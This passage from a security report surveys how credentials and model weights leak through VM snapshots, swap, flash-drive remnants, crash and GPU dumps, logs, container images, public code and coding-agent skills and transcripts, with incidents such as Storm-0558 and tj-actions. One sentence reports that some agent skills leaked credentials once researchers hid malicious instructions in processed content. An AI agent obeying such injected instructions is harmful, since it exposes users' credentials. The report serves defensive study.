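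Restoring a snapshot more than once can also duplicate secrets created after it was taken. Programs create encryption keys from random numbers, and the snapshot includes the internal state of the software that produces those numbers. Two machines restored from the same snapshot may therefore generate the same key. *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (Ristenpart and Yilek, 2010) showed that, with common software for encrypted web connections, reusing a snapshot could let an attacker break into encrypted sessions or even learn a server's private signing key. The signing key is exposed because the signature method, DSA, needs a new random number for each signature, and signing two different messages with the same number reveals the key.

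*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker et al., 2021) addresses both problems for services that start many small virtual machines. It proposes two interfaces. One would let a program mark memory to be erased when the machine is suspended, and the other would tell programs that they are running in a restored copy. Linux can now refresh its random number generator when the virtualization software signals that it has restored a machine. This doesn't help a program that keeps its own generator and never checks for the signal, and it doesn't replace keys or tokens created before the snapshot.

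### Swap and secrets in Kubernetes

Many companies use Kubernetes to schedule AI work, so its defaults affect whether secrets from that work can reach swap. Kubernetes runs programs in containers, which are isolated from one another but share the machine's kernel. It groups containers into pods and runs the pods on a cluster of machines called nodes.

For years, Kubernetes didn't support swap on Linux, and by default its software refused to start on a node that had any. *Fresh Swap Features for Linux Users in Kubernetes 1.32* (Kubernetes, 2025) attributes this to the difficulty of guaranteeing and accounting for each pod's memory. Keeping secrets from being swapped to disk was a side effect. Developers added experimental swap support in version 1.22 and declared it stable in version 1.34, according to the August 2025 release announcement (Kubernetes, 2025).

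Kubernetes clusters don't use swap automatically, even though support for it is stable. According to Kubernetes' *Swap memory management*, last updated in June 2026 for version 1.36, the kubelet, the program that manages each node, still doesn't start by default on a Linux node with swap. If an administrator allows swap on the node, the kubelet and other programs outside the pods can use it, but pods can't until the administrator changes a second setting. On Windows, the kubelet doesn't start by default on a node without swap.

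The second setting gives some containers a share of the node's swap in proportion to the memory they request. If a container requests 16 of a node's 64 gigabytes of memory and 20 gigabytes of swap are available to pods, it can use up to 5 gigabytes of swap. Pods can't use swap if they request no memory, have high priority, or have requests equal to their limits. An operator can therefore keep a sensitive container out of swap by setting its memory request equal to its limit.

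When Kubernetes mounts secrets as files inside a container, it keeps them in a memory-only file system and uses a Linux option to exclude them from swap. Linux officially supports this option from version 6.3, though some distributions have added it to older versions. If a node doesn't support it, Kubernetes logs a warning and continues, so the secrets can go to swap unless someone acts on the warning.

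The option protects only the mounted file. A program that reads a token from the file makes a copy in its own memory, and the kernel can swap that copy if the container is allowed to use swap. Kubernetes strongly recommends encrypting swap but leaves this to the administrator. In 2025, the project ran performance tests with 50 gigabytes of unencrypted swap, which is reasonable for test data but unsuitable for a cluster that handles credentials.

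### Old copies on solid-state drives

An administrator who finds a secret in an old swap file or snapshot might try to overwrite the file. This generally works on a hard disk, but solid-state drives use flash memory, where the original survives for a time. Gutmann warned of this and explained that the drives write new data elsewhere to spread out wear. They also do so because writing to flash can only change ones to zeros. To turn zeros back into ones, the drive has to erase a whole block, usually 64 to 256 pages, so it writes the new data to an empty page instead.

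In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues tested how much old data this leaves. They filled drives with recognizable patterns, applied an erasure method, dismantled the drives and read the flash chips directly. In one test they wrote 1,000 small files and found up to 16 outdated copies of some of them. The drives they tested had 6 to 25% more flash than their advertised capacity, and the owner can't reach this extra space with ordinary read and write commands.

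They also tested 13 methods of overwriting single files on solid-state drives and a USB drive, and none reliably removed all the data. The table shows the share of the file's contents that the researchers recovered after some of these methods. Ranges cover repeated experiments.

| Method | Solid-state drives | USB drive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 4.3–91.3% | 99.4% |
| Gutmann's 35 passes | 0.8–4.3% | 71.7% |
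| US Department of Defense, seven passes | 0.01–4.1% | 0–8.9% |
| Pseudorandom data | 6.2–75.7% | 1.1% |
| Mac OS X secure trash | 67% | 9.8% |

These figures are minimums, because Wei and colleagues tried several methods on the same drive, and a later one might have overwritten data that an earlier one missed. Each test file was 1 gigabyte, so even 0.01% is about 100 kilobytes, enough to hold many access tokens. Overwriting all of a drive's free space 100 times also failed, leaving 79 to 87% of the deleted data on one solid-state drive.

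Erasing a whole drive worked better, but not reliably. Of 12 drives, eight reported that they supported a standard built-in erase command. One of these encrypted its data, so the researchers couldn't check the result. Four erased everything, and two did so only if their internal software had recently been reset, reporting an error otherwise. The last drive reported success but erased nothing, and a computer could still open its file system. Overwriting the whole drive twice was enough in most cases, but one drive still held about a gigabyte of old data after 20 passes.

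Wei and colleagues suggested changing the drive's firmware to turn the remaining 1s in an outdated page into 0s. This caused no errors on chips that store one bit per cell, but on denser chips it corrupted another page that shared the same cells, so the drive would have to move that page's data first. They implemented the idea only in a simulator. The drives they tested are now old, so the failure rates don't apply to current products. But flash still can't overwrite data in place, and an owner still has few ways to check what a drive has erased.

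### What NIST now recommends

In September 2025, NIST replaced its 2014 guidance on erasing storage media with Revision 2. The July 2025 draft uses "clearing" for methods that protect against ordinary access and "purging" for methods that protect against laboratory attacks, much as Goldston did. A drive may be reusable after purging, but not after the third method, destroying.

The draft warns that overwriting a flash drive doesn't reach every part of it, and that people who keep using methods designed for magnetic disks may be exposing their data. It also advises against the old practice of overwriting a disk many times with different patterns, because the extra passes add very little protection. A drive's own erase commands can reach more of the storage, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented them correctly, and the failures that Wei and colleagues found give reason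 to doubt that.

KillDisk, which sells software for overwriting disks, notes that the final version keeps the warning about flash. KillDisk also acknowledges that overwriting from the host computer doesn't meet the purge standard on flash-based drives. For the details of most erasure techniques, the final version refers organizations to IEEE 2883, National Security Agency specifications or another approved standard. According to NIST, the document still has its own detailed guidance for cryptographic erase.

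### Erasing data by destroying the key

Cryptographic erase, like Provos's encrypted swap, makes data unreadable by destroying the encryption key. One of the drives that Wei and colleagues tested did this in less than a second. According to the NIST draft, it may be the only workable way to purge cloud storage, where customers have no access to the physical drives. A provider that uses a separate key for each customer can also erase one customer's data without affecting the others'.

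For the method to work, the owner must have encrypted the data before storing them, because turning on encryption later may leave older, readable copies in place. The encryption must be strong enough to withstand an attack without the key. The owner must also destroy every copy of the key, or every copy of another key that protects it. In its draft, NIST warns against relying on the method if a backup or an escrow service, which holds spare keys, may have a copy of the key, unless the organization knows exactly how those copies were managed. NIST is also cautious about encryption software that stores its keys on the same drive as the data, where other programs may be able to reach them.

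Destroying an encrypted disk's key makes the data unreadable only if no copy of the key survives, which is hard to ensure on machines that save their memory. A hibernation file or snapshot may contain the key if the disk was in use when the memory was saved. If it does, anyone with both that file or snapshot and the encrypted disk can still read the data after the official copy of the key is destroyed.

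Wei and colleagues doubted that manufacturers would always erase the encryption key properly, given the bugs in their other erase commands. Taking the drive apart doesn't show whether the key is gone, because the chips contain only encrypted data whether or not a copy of the key survives. They favoured a method called SAFE, which destroys the key and then erases every block, so that an inspector can at least confirm that the blocks were erased.

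### Backups and the 2023 Microsoft exposure

Backups are designed to survive the loss of the original, so they also preserve any secrets that were on the machine. They may have different access rules from the original and are often kept for much longer.

In June 2023, the security company Wiz found that a link published by Microsoft's AI research division gave access to backups of two employees' workstations. The division had posted the link on GitHub so that people could download open-source image-recognition models, but the token in the link mistakenly opened the whole storage account rather than just the models. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the account also held 38 terabytes of private data. The backups included passwords to Microsoft services, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

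The token also let anyone with the link change or delete files. An attacker could have replaced the models with versions that ran malicious code on the computers of people who downloaded them.

Microsoft's researchers published the token in July 2020 with an expiry date in October 2021. The day after it expired, they extended it to 2051. The storage account was open to anyone with the link for almost three years, until Microsoft revoked the token two days after Wiz reported the problem. Both employees had left the company by the time of Microsoft's report, but their backups were still in the account.

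Microsoft (2023) said the incident exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. This is consistent with Wiz finding passwords if the passwords had stopped working, but Microsoft didn't say whether they had. Neither company reported that anyone other than Wiz's researchers had used the link to read the backups.

Microsoft's own scanning system detected the link before Wiz did, but Microsoft wrongly dismissed the alert as a false positive. The company has since fixed the cause and expanded its scans to look for tokens with excessive permissions or very late expiry dates. It recommends that such tokens last an hour or less and cover as few files as possible. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything shared outside the company, so that the same mistake would have exposed only files Microsoft intended to publish.

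## Crash dumps and debugging files

A crash dump copies memory so that engineers can find out why a program failed, whereas swap files and snapshots copy it so that a machine can keep running or resume later. Engineers often read the dump on a different machine from the one that crashed, typically one with email and web access, and may pass it on to colleagues or another company. Debugging therefore tends to move memory contents from a protected system to a more open one.

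### What a dump contains

When a processor can't carry out an instruction, for example because a program tried to use memory that doesn't belong to it, the processor passes control to the operating system. As Kaichao You explains in *CUDA Core Dump* (2025), the operating system normally ends the program, but administrators can configure it to save the program's memory and state to a file first.

A full dump of a program holds nearly everything the program had in memory, including the keys it was using, the requests it was handling and any leftover data in freed memory that it hadn't yet reused. Dumps of a whole machine can also include the kernel's memory. A reduced dump, which Windows calls a minidump, usually holds the processor's registers, the stack of each thread and a list of the loaded libraries. This is often enough to show which line of code failed.

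Reduced dumps are too small to hold a large model's weights, but they can hold a credential. Chow and colleagues found copies of passwords on the stacks of Apache and Emacs, and the stack is the part of memory a reduced dump is most likely to keep.

Linux lets administrators choose which kinds of memory go into a dump. By default, it leaves out most memory that a program has mapped directly from a file. As with swap, weights are therefore mainly at risk if the program has copied them into its own buffer.

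Crash-handling software commonly deletes old dumps after days or weeks, but a copy that an engineer has attached to a bug report or moved to another server remains until somebody deletes it.

### Who can open a dump on Linux

Linux can pass a dump to a separate program called a crash handler, which controls where the dump is stored and who may read it. Ubuntu uses Apport. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and 10 and Fedora use systemd-coredump, according to Qualys (2025), a security company. Each handler stores dumps in a fixed directory.

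Users can generally read the dumps of their own programs, since those programs could read only what the user could already read. But some programs run with more rights than the person who starts them. A program that checks passwords, for instance, has to read a file of password hashes that ordinary users can't open. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an attacker who has one can test guesses against it. If the program crashes, its dump may contain the hashes, so only the administrator should be able to read it.

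Before December 2022, systemd-coredump let users read the dumps of programs that had run with extra rights. Its developers fixed this by making it check whether the crashed program had such rights. In May 2025, Qualys' *Local information disclosure in apport and systemd-coredump* showed that this check (CVE-2025-4598) and a similar one in Apport (CVE-2025-5054) could examine the wrong program. A local user could replace the crashed program with an ordinary one before the check and then read the dump. Qualys used these flaws to obtain password hashes on Ubuntu 24.04 and on Fedora 40 and 41.

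Qualys then found a second problem in systemd-coredump. The kernel keeps a flag for each program that indicates whether ordinary users may see its memory, but the handler wasn't using it. This exposed the memory of some system services that start with full administrator rights. Qualys used their dumps to obtain password hashes, other users' scheduled tasks and half of the private key that identifies the machine to people logging in over SSH.

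The two problems were not equally serious. Octavio Galland (2025) announced the fix on behalf of Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, in *Apport local information disclosure vulnerability fixes available*. He rated the severity of both CVEs 4.7 out of 10 because an attacker needs local access and the attack is complex. He considered the real-world impact limited because the demonstrated attack yielded only hashed passwords. That seems fair for Apport, but Qualys called the attack on system services powerful and expected others could extend it to more secrets. Neither problem lets an outsider into a machine, so they matter most on machines shared by people or agents that don't trust one another.

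The fix requires handlers to always check the kernel's flag before letting an ordinary user read a dump. The kernel also now gives the handler a reference to the crashed program, so the handler can detect whether another program has taken its place. Kernel developer Christian Brauner added this feature while Qualys was still coordinating the disclosure with the Linux distributions. Administrators who couldn't update at once could turn off dumps for all programs that change their privileges, but then they couldn't investigate those programs' crashes.

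### The Microsoft signing key

In 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into Microsoft's email service using a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. Anyone with such a key can make a valid token for any account it covers. This key should have worked only for consumer email, but Microsoft's mail system didn't check which kind of key had signed a token, so the key also opened business and government accounts.

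According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 and alerted Microsoft.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it was still replacing its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had no system to warn staff that an active key was getting old. A copy of the key from 2021 would therefore still have worked in 2023.

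In September 2023, Microsoft published an account of how the group had probably obtained the key:

1. In April 2021, the system that signed consumer tokens crashed and produced a dump. Microsoft's dumps are supposed to leave out sensitive data, but a race condition, a fault that depends on the exact timing of events, let the key into this one.
2. Microsoft's systems didn't notice the key in the dump.
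3. Staff moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which was connected to the internet. Microsoft's credential scans missed the key there as well.
4. Storm-0558 later took over the corporate account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment.

On the production network, Microsoft required background checks, dedicated accounts and special workstations, and it blocked email and web browsing because hackers often get in through them. The corporate network allowed email and web browsing. Microsoft no longer had logs that could show whether anyone had taken the key, but it called this route the most probable one.

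The Board found that Microsoft had no evidence the key was ever in a crash dump. The company had only worked out that such a leak was technically possible. Soon after publishing its account, Microsoft realized it had not found a dump containing the key, and it told the Board so in November 2023. It didn't correct the public account until 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked repeatedly. Microsoft had argued that the errors were "not material." The Board disagreed, because customers who believe a company has found the cause of a break-in also tend to believe the company has fixed it.

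Microsoft also corrected its account of the race condition, which had affected whether the dump could leave the secure environment, not whether it could contain the key. In September, the company had described moving the dump as consistent with standard debugging practice. It now explained that the dump could have been moved because its rules did not prohibit this at the time, though they do today. Microsoft also acknowledged finding limitations in its credential-scanning tools.

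The crash dump was one of 46 hypotheses that Microsoft drew up in June 2023. According to the Board, others included an insider who stole the key when Microsoft created it and an adversary with a quantum computer that could break the encryption. Microsoft was still investigating them nine months later. The table shows the status of the main claims when the Board finished its review in March 2024.

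| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Storm-0558 forged tokens with the 2016 key | Established |
| The group had access to Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer's account in 2021 | Reported by Microsoft to the Board |
| The 2021 intrusion led to the theft of the key | Microsoft's belief, without direct evidence |
| A crash dump contained the key | Possible, but Microsoft found no such dump |
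| The key left the secure environment through an operational error | Microsoft's leading hypothesis |
| The group took the key from the debugging environment | Part of the same hypothesis, with no logs to confirm it |

According to the Board, Microsoft came to see the crash dump theory as no more likely than the others. But in its correction, Microsoft still gave as its leading hypothesis that the key had reached the debugging environment by mistake. Both accounts can be true if the key got there in a file other than a crash dump, but Microsoft hasn't identified one.

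The case is therefore weak evidence that crash dumps leak keys, but better evidence that Microsoft handled its dumps poorly. Microsoft acknowledged that its rules once allowed dumps to leave the secure environment and that its scanning had gaps. The key also remained valid longer than Microsoft kept the logs that might have shown who took it, so Microsoft couldn't confirm or rule out its theory.

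According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025), Microsoft has since moved its consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware protects from the machine's operator. Charlie Bell, Microsoft's head of security, still described the attacker's methods as ones "we suspect the actor used." SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Purges Dormant Azure Tenants, Rotates Keys to Prevent Repeat Nation-State Hack* reported that Microsoft now keeps all its token-signing keys in such machines or in hardware security modules and replaces the keys automatically.

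A hardware security module is a device that signs data without releasing the key. If the key never enters a server's ordinary memory, a dump of that memory can't contain it. A confidential virtual machine gives less protection against crash dumps, because a program that crashes inside one could still write its own memory to a file. In either case, replacing keys automatically limits how long a stolen copy works.

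### GPU crash dumps

While a model is in use, its weights are usually in GPU memory, and GPUs can produce their own crash dumps. According to NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*, part of the documentation for its CUDA programming platform, these dumps are off by default. When a developer turns them on, they include all accessible memory regions unless the developer chooses otherwise.

| Setting | What the GPU dump includes |
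|---|---|
| Default, once dumps are on | All accessible memory |
| Lightweight | Details of the error, without the contents of GPU memory |
| Faulted contexts only | Only programs' GPU contexts in which an error occurred |
| Log only | No dump file, but details of the error go to a log |

A context is the state that a program keeps on the GPU, including its memory. Limiting the dump to faulted contexts doesn't protect the weights if the program running the model failed. The lightweight and log-only settings keep the weights out of the dump.

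Kaichao You, who works on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, recommends leaving GPU memory out of dumps when debugging because, he says, large models fill almost all of it and a full dump would take up hundreds of gigabytes. He also advises against turning on GPU dumps in production because they can slow the program down. Both recommendations happen to protect the weights, but an engineer with enough disk space and a difficult bug might reasonably ignore them.

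Some full dumps are smaller. In *CUDA coredump file corrupted*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user posted a log from an eight-GPU machine. It shows the software starting to write about 16.8 gigabytes of GPU memory to a file in the user's working directory. The log doesn't show what that memory contained. For comparison, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes at the common size of two bytes per parameter. A very large model usually runs on several GPUs and sometimes on several machines, so one dump may hold only part of its weights.

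You's advice on where to store the dump is less helpful for security. Many AI programs run in containers, and the system often destroys the container when the program fails, along with any dump inside it. He therefore suggests writing dumps to permanent storage outside the container. Engineers need this to investigate the crash, but it means the dump is no longer deleted automatically, and the access rules of the new location may let more people read it.

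vLLM's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* describes how engineers can trigger a GPU dump by hand when a program hangs, without waiting for a crash. NVIDIA's documentation lists this as a separate option, also off by default. According to the same documentation, dump settings made in a program's environment before CUDA starts permanently override any the program makes later. A developer who turns dumps off in the code therefore can't be sure they stay off, because whoever controls how the program starts can turn them on in the environment.

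When GPU dumps are enabled, NVIDIA's software by default also dumps the program's main memory after a GPU error. This second file reportedly contained little of use for debugging, but main memory is where a program normally keeps its access tokens and users' requests. An operator who excludes GPU memory from dumps may therefore still end up with a file that contains credentials.

Some AI software saves users' requests on purpose. SGLang, another program for running language models, has an option to set a folder for crash diagnostics. After a crash, it saves the requests in progress and recent completed ones there, along with its settings and the command that started the server. Replaying the requests is a good way to reproduce a fault, but the file may contain entire private conversations. It also contains any password or access key that the operator put in the command. The same option turns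 on GPU dumps by default on NVIDIA hardware.

A full GPU dump can capture a complete working copy of the weights, rather than the scattered remnants found in freed memory. A thief would still have to work out how the program had arranged the weights.

### Removing private data from crash reports

Many companies collect crash reports from their customers' computers, and neither the company nor the customer knows in advance what the memory in a report will contain. Researchers have tried to remove private data before a report leaves the machine.

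Broadwell, Harren and Sastry (2003) introduced Scrash, the tool that relies on programmers to mark sensitive data. It analyses a C program's code to find where else the marked data can go. It then changes the program to keep all of this data in a separate part of memory, which it leaves out of the crash report. The researchers reported that this slowed programs only slightly and needed little work from developers.

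This approach would suit model weights well, because they sit in a few large buffers that a programmer can easily identify. Credentials are harder to protect this way, because they pass through a lot of other software and Scrash can only protect data in code it has analysed and changed.

*Better Bug Reporting with Better Privacy* (Castro, Costa and Martin, 2008) describes a system that lets a company reproduce a crash without receiving the customer's data. The system works out which conditions the input had to meet for the program to take the path that led to the crash, then generates a different input that meets the same conditions. For example, if a program fails whenever a name in a document is longer than 64 characters, the company could receive a document with 65 meaningless characters in place of the customer's text, and the program would fail in the same way.

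The substitute input still reveals some information about the original, because it has to meet the same conditions. If the program checks whether a field contains a particular word, the substitute may have to contain that word too. Castro and colleagues therefore measured how much information each report revealed, so that users could decide whether to send it. In their tests with real faults, the reports revealed almost no private information. The method is less suitable for faults that depend on timing, such as the race condition in Microsoft's account, because the same input may not cause the crash again.

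Crash reports can expose credentials when they aren't filtered effectively. In *Crashing Privacy*, Satvat and Saxena (2018) searched crash reports gathered from a web browser over six years and found more than 20,000 session identifiers and tokens, about 600 passwords and some 9,000 email addresses. Many of the tokens had probably expired by then. They proposed removing sensitive data on the user's computer before the browser sends the report, and expected this not to interfere with fixing bugs.

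Filters that remove sensitive data from crash dumps work best on data with a recognizable form, such as an email address or a token with a standard prefix. They are more likely to miss a password, which can be any string of characters, or part of an encryption key, which looks like random data. Leaving whole regions of memory out of a dump is more reliable because software doesn't have to recognize each secret, but it gives engineers less information for debugging.

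### The Claude Code source map

Developers also create debugging files when they build a program. Companies usually compress JavaScript code before publishing it, which makes it hard to read. A debugging file called a source map lets engineers translate the compressed code back into the original. If the source code is meant to stay private, the source map needs to stay inside the company.

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a source map in version 2.1.88 of its coding agent, Claude Code. It published this version on npm, a public registry where developers download software. According to VentureBeat, the map was a 59.8-megabyte file intended for internal debugging. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that the map pointed to an archive of the full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage. The archive held nearly 2,000 files with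 about 512,000 lines of code.

The leak exposed the software that gives the model instructions, connects it to tools and limits what it does. It also revealed unreleased features and internal data on model performance. It did not expose the model's weights, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*. Anthropic stated that no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved, and described the leak as a packaging mistake caused by human error, not a security breach. Thousands of developers examined the code within hours, so they would probably have found any working credential in it quickly.

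Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that the code could still help skilled attackers by revealing how Anthropic's internal systems work. He thought somebody had bypassed the normal release checks, but Anthropic denied this. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025, so the company already had reason to check its packages for such files.

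Anthropic withdrew the package, but by then people had made more than 40,000 copies of the code on GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

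## Logs, telemetry and build files

According to Anthropic, the source code it leaked in March 2026 contained no credentials. Other developers regularly publish credentials with their software or write them into logs. Like crash dumps, logs help engineers find faults, but a program produces a dump only when it fails, while a busy server adds to its logs every second. A log entry is far too small to hold a model's weights, so logs mostly put credentials at risk.

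### How secrets get into records

Secrets often enter logs because developers record more than they need to diagnose a fault. A program that calls a web service usually sends its access token in a header, a labelled line at the start of the request. If a developer logs all the headers to find out why requests are failing, the token goes into the log too.

Error reports can include secrets from environment variables, the named settings a program receives when it starts. Developers often put passwords and keys there to keep them out of the code, but an error-reporting tool that saves these variables also saves the passwords and keys in them. Traces, which record the steps of a request or task, may include the command that started a program and any password in that command.

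Build files can retain secrets that someone has tried to delete. A container image is a package with a program and everything it needs to run. Docker, the best-known tool for making images, builds them in layers, each of which stores the changes from one step. If one step copies in a key and a later step deletes it, the key doesn't appear in the running container, but anyone who downloads the image can find it in the earlier layer. Similarly, a password deleted from the current code remains in the project's version control history.

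Companies commonly send the logs from all their servers to a central search system, move older entries to an archive and pay outside vendors to collect errors or traces. If a server logs a token once, the company can end up with five copies: the original file, two in a search index that stores everything twice in case a disk fails, one in the archive and one at a vendor. Deleting the log file on the server removes only one of them. The vendor's copy is also subject to another company's access rules and retention periods.

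### Secrets in container images

Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, searched 337,171 container images for private keys and API secrets. Most came from Docker Hub, the largest public library of images. The rest came from 8,076 private registries, image stores that organizations run themselves and had left open to the internet. The researchers found the Docker Hub images through search terms and took one from each repository, so their sample of the site wasn't random.

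Many of the first matches were false. One example key from the documentation of an Amazon library appeared 291,949 times, and files of DNA sequences also matched the patterns for API secrets. The researchers filtered out known test keys, obvious placeholders and files in places where libraries usually keep examples. For ethical reasons, they didn't try any of the API secrets, so they couldn't tell how many still worked.

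After filtering, 28,621 images (8.5%) contained at least one secret. The share was 9.0% on Docker Hub and 6.3% in the private registries. Together, these images contained 52,107 different private keys and 3,158 API secrets, including 1,213 for Amazon's cloud.

Private keys are easier to check than API secrets, because a server reveals the matching public key when someone connects to it. Dahlmanns and colleagues scanned the internet and found 275,269 servers that relied on 740 of the leaked keys. Anyone who has downloaded an image containing one of these keys can impersonate the servers that use it. Most of the private keys came from commands that ran while Docker was building the image, such as a command that creates a key. Every container started from that image then gets the same key. Creating the key when the container starts avoids this.

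Images can also be big enough to hold model weights. The largest layers in the study were about 30 gigabytes, nearly twice the size of an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers searched only for keys and API secrets, so they have no figures on weights, but some repository names in the open registries suggested confidential software. A company that stores an image containing a private model in such a registry makes the model publicly available.

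### Secrets in public code

The largest counts of secrets in public code come from GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding them. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in 1.94 billion public commits (saved sets of changes) made on GitHub in 2025. That was 34% more new secrets than the year before, and up from 11 million in 2021.

The number of commits grew even faster, by 43%. By these figures, the rate fell slightly, to about one secret for every 68 commits, and the increase in leaks came from people publishing more code. But secrets for AI services grew faster than commits. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 of them, up 81%, and noted that GitHub's own filter is more likely to miss keys from newer vendors.

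Commits made with Claude Code contained secrets 3.2% of the time, against a baseline of 1.5%, according to daily.dev's summary of GitGuardian's report. The agent may not have caused the difference, since people who use coding agents may also work on projects that need more API keys. According to the same summary, internal repositories were six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, and 64% of the valid secrets leaked in 2022 were still unrevoked in 2026. GitGuardian benefits commercially from alarming numbers, and its counts depend on what its software recognizes. But the 64% figure matters even if it is somewhat too high, because finding a leaked credential does little good until its owner revokes it.

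### Credentials leaked by agent tools

Skills, which many agents can install, have added a new way for credentials to leak. A skill is a package of instructions and code for a particular job, such as collecting data from websites. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a large public marketplace. They narrowed the sample to 3,156 by searching the code and instructions for signs of risky credential handling. They then ran each of these skills with Claude Code in a sandbox containing uniquely marked fake credentials and tracked where the markers appeared. Three reviewers examined the 1,427 suspicious cases.

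The reviewers confirmed that 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials. Of these, 83 were malicious and 437 leaked credentials through carelessness. The table shows the problems in the second group, where some skills had more than one.

| How the skill exposed credentials | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Printed them in logs, debugging output or responses | 1,007 | 352 |
| Contained them in code, documentation or settings files | 249 | 107 |
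| Passed them in command lines or web addresses | 110 | 77 |
| Left them in temporary files, caches or command histories | 5 | 5 |

Printing a token while testing a program used to be fairly harmless, because the text appeared on the developer's own screen. When an agent runs the program, the agent software captures the printed text and gives it to the model. The token becomes part of the conversation, and someone who can influence the agent may get it to repeat the token. In one skill for Google's office software, a line of debugging code printed the tokens for the user's account. Another 237 skills behaved normally until researchers hid malicious instructions in the content the skills processed.

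About 72% of the skills with credentials in their files showed signs of AI-assisted development. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that coding assistants spread bad habits, but they don't give the share for skills without leaks, so the 72% may simply reflect how most people now write skills. Their finding about removal is firmer. After they reported the problems, developers removed most of the credentials from their code, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks (independent copies made by other users).

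Similar problems affect MCP servers, programs that connect models to outside tools and data through a common protocol. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) examined 10,655 of them and found that 1,317 (12.4%) risked leaking private information. One cause was that developers add detailed logs, error traces and temporary caches because they can't easily see what happens between an agent's tool calls. The percentage isn't comparable with the 3.1% for skills, because it covers private information of all kinds and counts possible leaks found by analysing code.

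### The tj-actions compromise

In March 2025, an attacker altered the build component tj-actions/changed-files so that it wrote secrets into build logs. The component lists the files that a code change affects and runs on GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software on temporary machines called runners. More than 23,000 repositories used the component, according to Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025), an investigation by the security company Palo Alto Networks.

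A build often needs credentials, for example to publish the finished program, and the runner holds them in memory. The altered component copied them from there into the build's log, which anyone can read if the repository is public. In *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, Esler (2025) reported that the attacker had attached the malicious code to all 361 tagged versions of the component. The malicious code therefore reached even projects that specified an older version by its tag, but not those that specified an exact commit.

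The attacker got in using a token that allowed changes to tj-actions' code. Unit 42 traced the token's exposure to reviewdog, another component, which ran during tj-actions' own builds. The attacker first targeted an open-source project of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase but wasn't able to use Coinbase's secrets.

Only a small share of the repositories that referred to the component leaked secrets. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reported an analysis by the security company Endor Labs, which found that 614 of 5,416 such repositories ran the component during the attack and 218 leaked secrets. Most of the leaked secrets were GitHub tokens that expired within 24 hours, and many stopped working as soon as the build ended. The logs also contained credentials for Docker Hub, Amazon's cloud and the npm package registry, which can remain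 valid much longer. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, also lists private keys.

When GitGuardian tested secrets from the logs, it could confirm only 1% as still valid, and many projects had already cleared their logs. SecurityWeek's *Impact, Root Cause of GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack Revealed* reported that, at that time, there was no evidence anyone had collected the secrets.

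GitHub's runner masks secrets in build logs by hiding any text that exactly matches a secret it has been given. The malicious code evaded this by writing the secrets in an encoded form, which anyone could easily decode. OX Security found secrets encoded this way in one project's public log. GitHub's *Secrets* documentation page warns that redaction "is not guaranteed" because a secret can change form in many ways, and that the runner can hide only the secrets used in the current job.

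Masking can also fail without an attacker. If a developer stores several values as one secret and the build extracts one of them, GitHub's masking can't recognize the extracted value because it differs from the stored string, according to Datadog, a monitoring company. GitHub's *Secrets reference* therefore advises against storing structured data as a secret.

Masking is meant to catch accidents like a stray print command. In the tj-actions case, hostile code ran on the same machine as the masking software and controlled how the secrets were written. Better masking might have kept them out of the log, but the code could then have sent them somewhere else. Most of the tokens were short-lived, which did more to limit the harm. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told SC Media UK that an attacker would have had to use such a token while the build was still running.

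### What agents write down

Coding agents record their sessions so that users can resume them or check what the agent did. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, saves every prompt, response, tool call and approval to a file on the user's computer, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI Session Transcripts*. Archiving a session hides it from the list but leaves the file on the disk, as Vaughan (2026) notes in *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle*.

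Claude Code also writes everything that passes through a tool to a transcript, including file contents and command output. Anthropic warns in its documentation that if a tool reads a file of passwords or a command prints a credential, the value goes into the transcript. The transcripts aren't encrypted, and only the operating system's file permissions protect them. Claude Code keeps different types of records for different lengths of time.

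| Record | When Claude Code deletes it |
|---|---|
| Transcripts of command-line sessions | After 30 days, unless the user changes the period |
| Transcripts from the Claude Desktop and Cowork apps | Not by default, though users and employers can set a limit |
| The agent's temporary working files | With the transcript |
| Heap snapshots, which are copies of the program's memory made for debugging | Never |

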